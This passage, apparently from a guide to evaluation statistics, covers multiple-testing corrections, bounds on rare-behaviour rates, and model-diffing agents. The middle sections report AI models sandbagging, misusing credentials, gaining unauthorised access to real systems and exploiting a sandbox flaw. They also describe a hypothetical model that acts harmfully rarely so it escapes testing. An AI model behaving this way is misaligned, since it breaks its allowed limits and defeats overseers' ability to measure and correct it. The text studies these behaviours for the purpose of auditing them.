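She finds the largest k whose p-value is below its threshold and accepts that result and all those before it. Suppose the seven smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0010, 0.0019, 0.0030, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04. The fourth is below its threshold of 0.0033, and no later p-value is below its own, so this procedure accepts four results. Bonferroni accepts one, and the uncorrected test accepts seven. This procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

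For choosing which behaviours to investigate in a safety audit, controlling the false discovery rate is usually better than a Bonferroni correction, because letting a regression reach users is worse than doing some extra testing after a false alarm. Bonferroni suits a public claim that one particular behaviour has changed.

If a release must pass non-inferiority tests on all 60 behaviours, the false-pass rate needs no correction for multiple tests, because one bad behaviour is enough to fail the release. But an acceptable release may fail by chance. If each test had 99% power, meaning a 99% chance of passing an acceptable release, and the tests were independent, all 60 would pass only 55% of the time. At 80% power, all 60 would pass less than once in 500,000 times. A developer should name a few primary behaviours in advance, collect enough data to test those properly, and use the rest to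 screen for problems.

### Severe behaviour that never appears in the test

Some behaviours are so harmful that the evaluator cares about a rate of one in a million, and averages are useless for these. If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

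upper limit ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The limit is one-sided, so it is slightly lower than the upper end of the two-sided Wilson interval. Finding no cases in 4,100 independent sessions would still be consistent with a rate of up to 0.07%, or about 730 cases per million sessions.

Anthropic checked 500 randomly chosen transcripts from chemical and biological tests and 300 from cyber tests for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. A grader model rated none of them above 1 out of 10. This rules out sandbagging rates above about 0.6% in the chemical and biological tests and about 1% in the cyber tests, assuming the grader would have recognised sandbagging.

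A trial should count toward the sample size (n) only if it gave the model an opportunity to show the behaviour. On a fixed set of older training environments, Anthropic's classifier never flagged Mythos 5.1 for misusing credentials. Over the full training mix, which includes newer environments, the rate was 0.43%. The zero rate was accurate for the older set but didn't hold outside it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard it is to count both incidents and the opportunities for them. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but this is a poor estimate of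 the models' propensity because all four incidents happened in one partner's tests, where the model was told it had no internet access but did, and most of the 481 million transcripts came from other settings. Missed incidents also affect the upper limit on the rate. If a scan catches only half of all incidents, the limit after finding none in n transcripts doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

Rare events are also hard to compare between releases. With equal numbers of trials, five cases from the new model and none from the old one give a two-sided p-value of 0.06, and six and none give 0.03. Both models must be tested under the same conditions. One of Anthropic's partners found that Fable 5.1 had exploited a flaw in a sandbox once in thousands of trials, and a search of older records showed that Fable 5 had done the same. Opus 5 had been tested only after the partner fixed the flaw, so its clean record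 doesn't show whether it would have exploited it.

A model might even make a behaviour rare on purpose. Anthropic describes a model that acts harmfully rarely enough to do so a few times in deployment but never in testing. At a rate of one in 100,000 sessions, such a model would have a 96% chance of never acting harmfully in 4,100 test sessions, but would do so about 100 times in ten million. Anthropic accepts that no feasible number of audit sessions can characterise very rare behaviours well. Monitoring real use provides far more trials, but releases are harder to compare this way. When Fable 5.1 seemed slightly more likely to misstate users' wishes to other agents, Anthropic couldn't tell whether the difference came from the model or from its instructions and safeguards.

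### Agents that search for differences

A fixed list of behaviours can't reveal a change that nobody thought to measure. Researchers at Google DeepMind built model-diffing agents to look for such changes. Over at most ten turns, an agent writes its own prompts, sends them to two models, reads up to five replies per prompt from each, and chooses what to try next. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise.

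The researchers ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, which produced nearly 50 findings per pair. In one finding, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused to give instructions for violence, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only if the user mentioned self-harm. The researchers also tested a model whose developers had trained it to assume that every user is female. The agent missed this but found other differences that held up in spot checks, such as shorter answers and fewer statements that the model is an AI.

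When the researchers gave the agent two identical models, it seldom reported a difference, but the risk of a false finding grows with the number of habits it examines. Suppose two identical models each show some habit in 30% of replies. With five replies from each, there is about a 5% chance that one model shows the habit at least three times and the other never does. An agent that looked at 20 such habits would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one such split. The researchers expect substantially fewer false positives if one agent run proposes a difference and a separate run checks it.

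As when retesting a winning variant, the evaluator writes down the claim, including when the behaviour should occur, and tests it on new replies to prompts that the agent never used. If one model shows the behaviour in 30% of replies and the other in 45%, about 160 new prompts with one reply from each model give 80% power. Fewer are enough if pairing the replies by prompt reduces the noise. A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover only the claims tested at this stage, however many the agent considered during its search. If the claim is that the new release is more harmful, the evaluator also needs a margin for how large a difference counts, since two different models will always differ in something.
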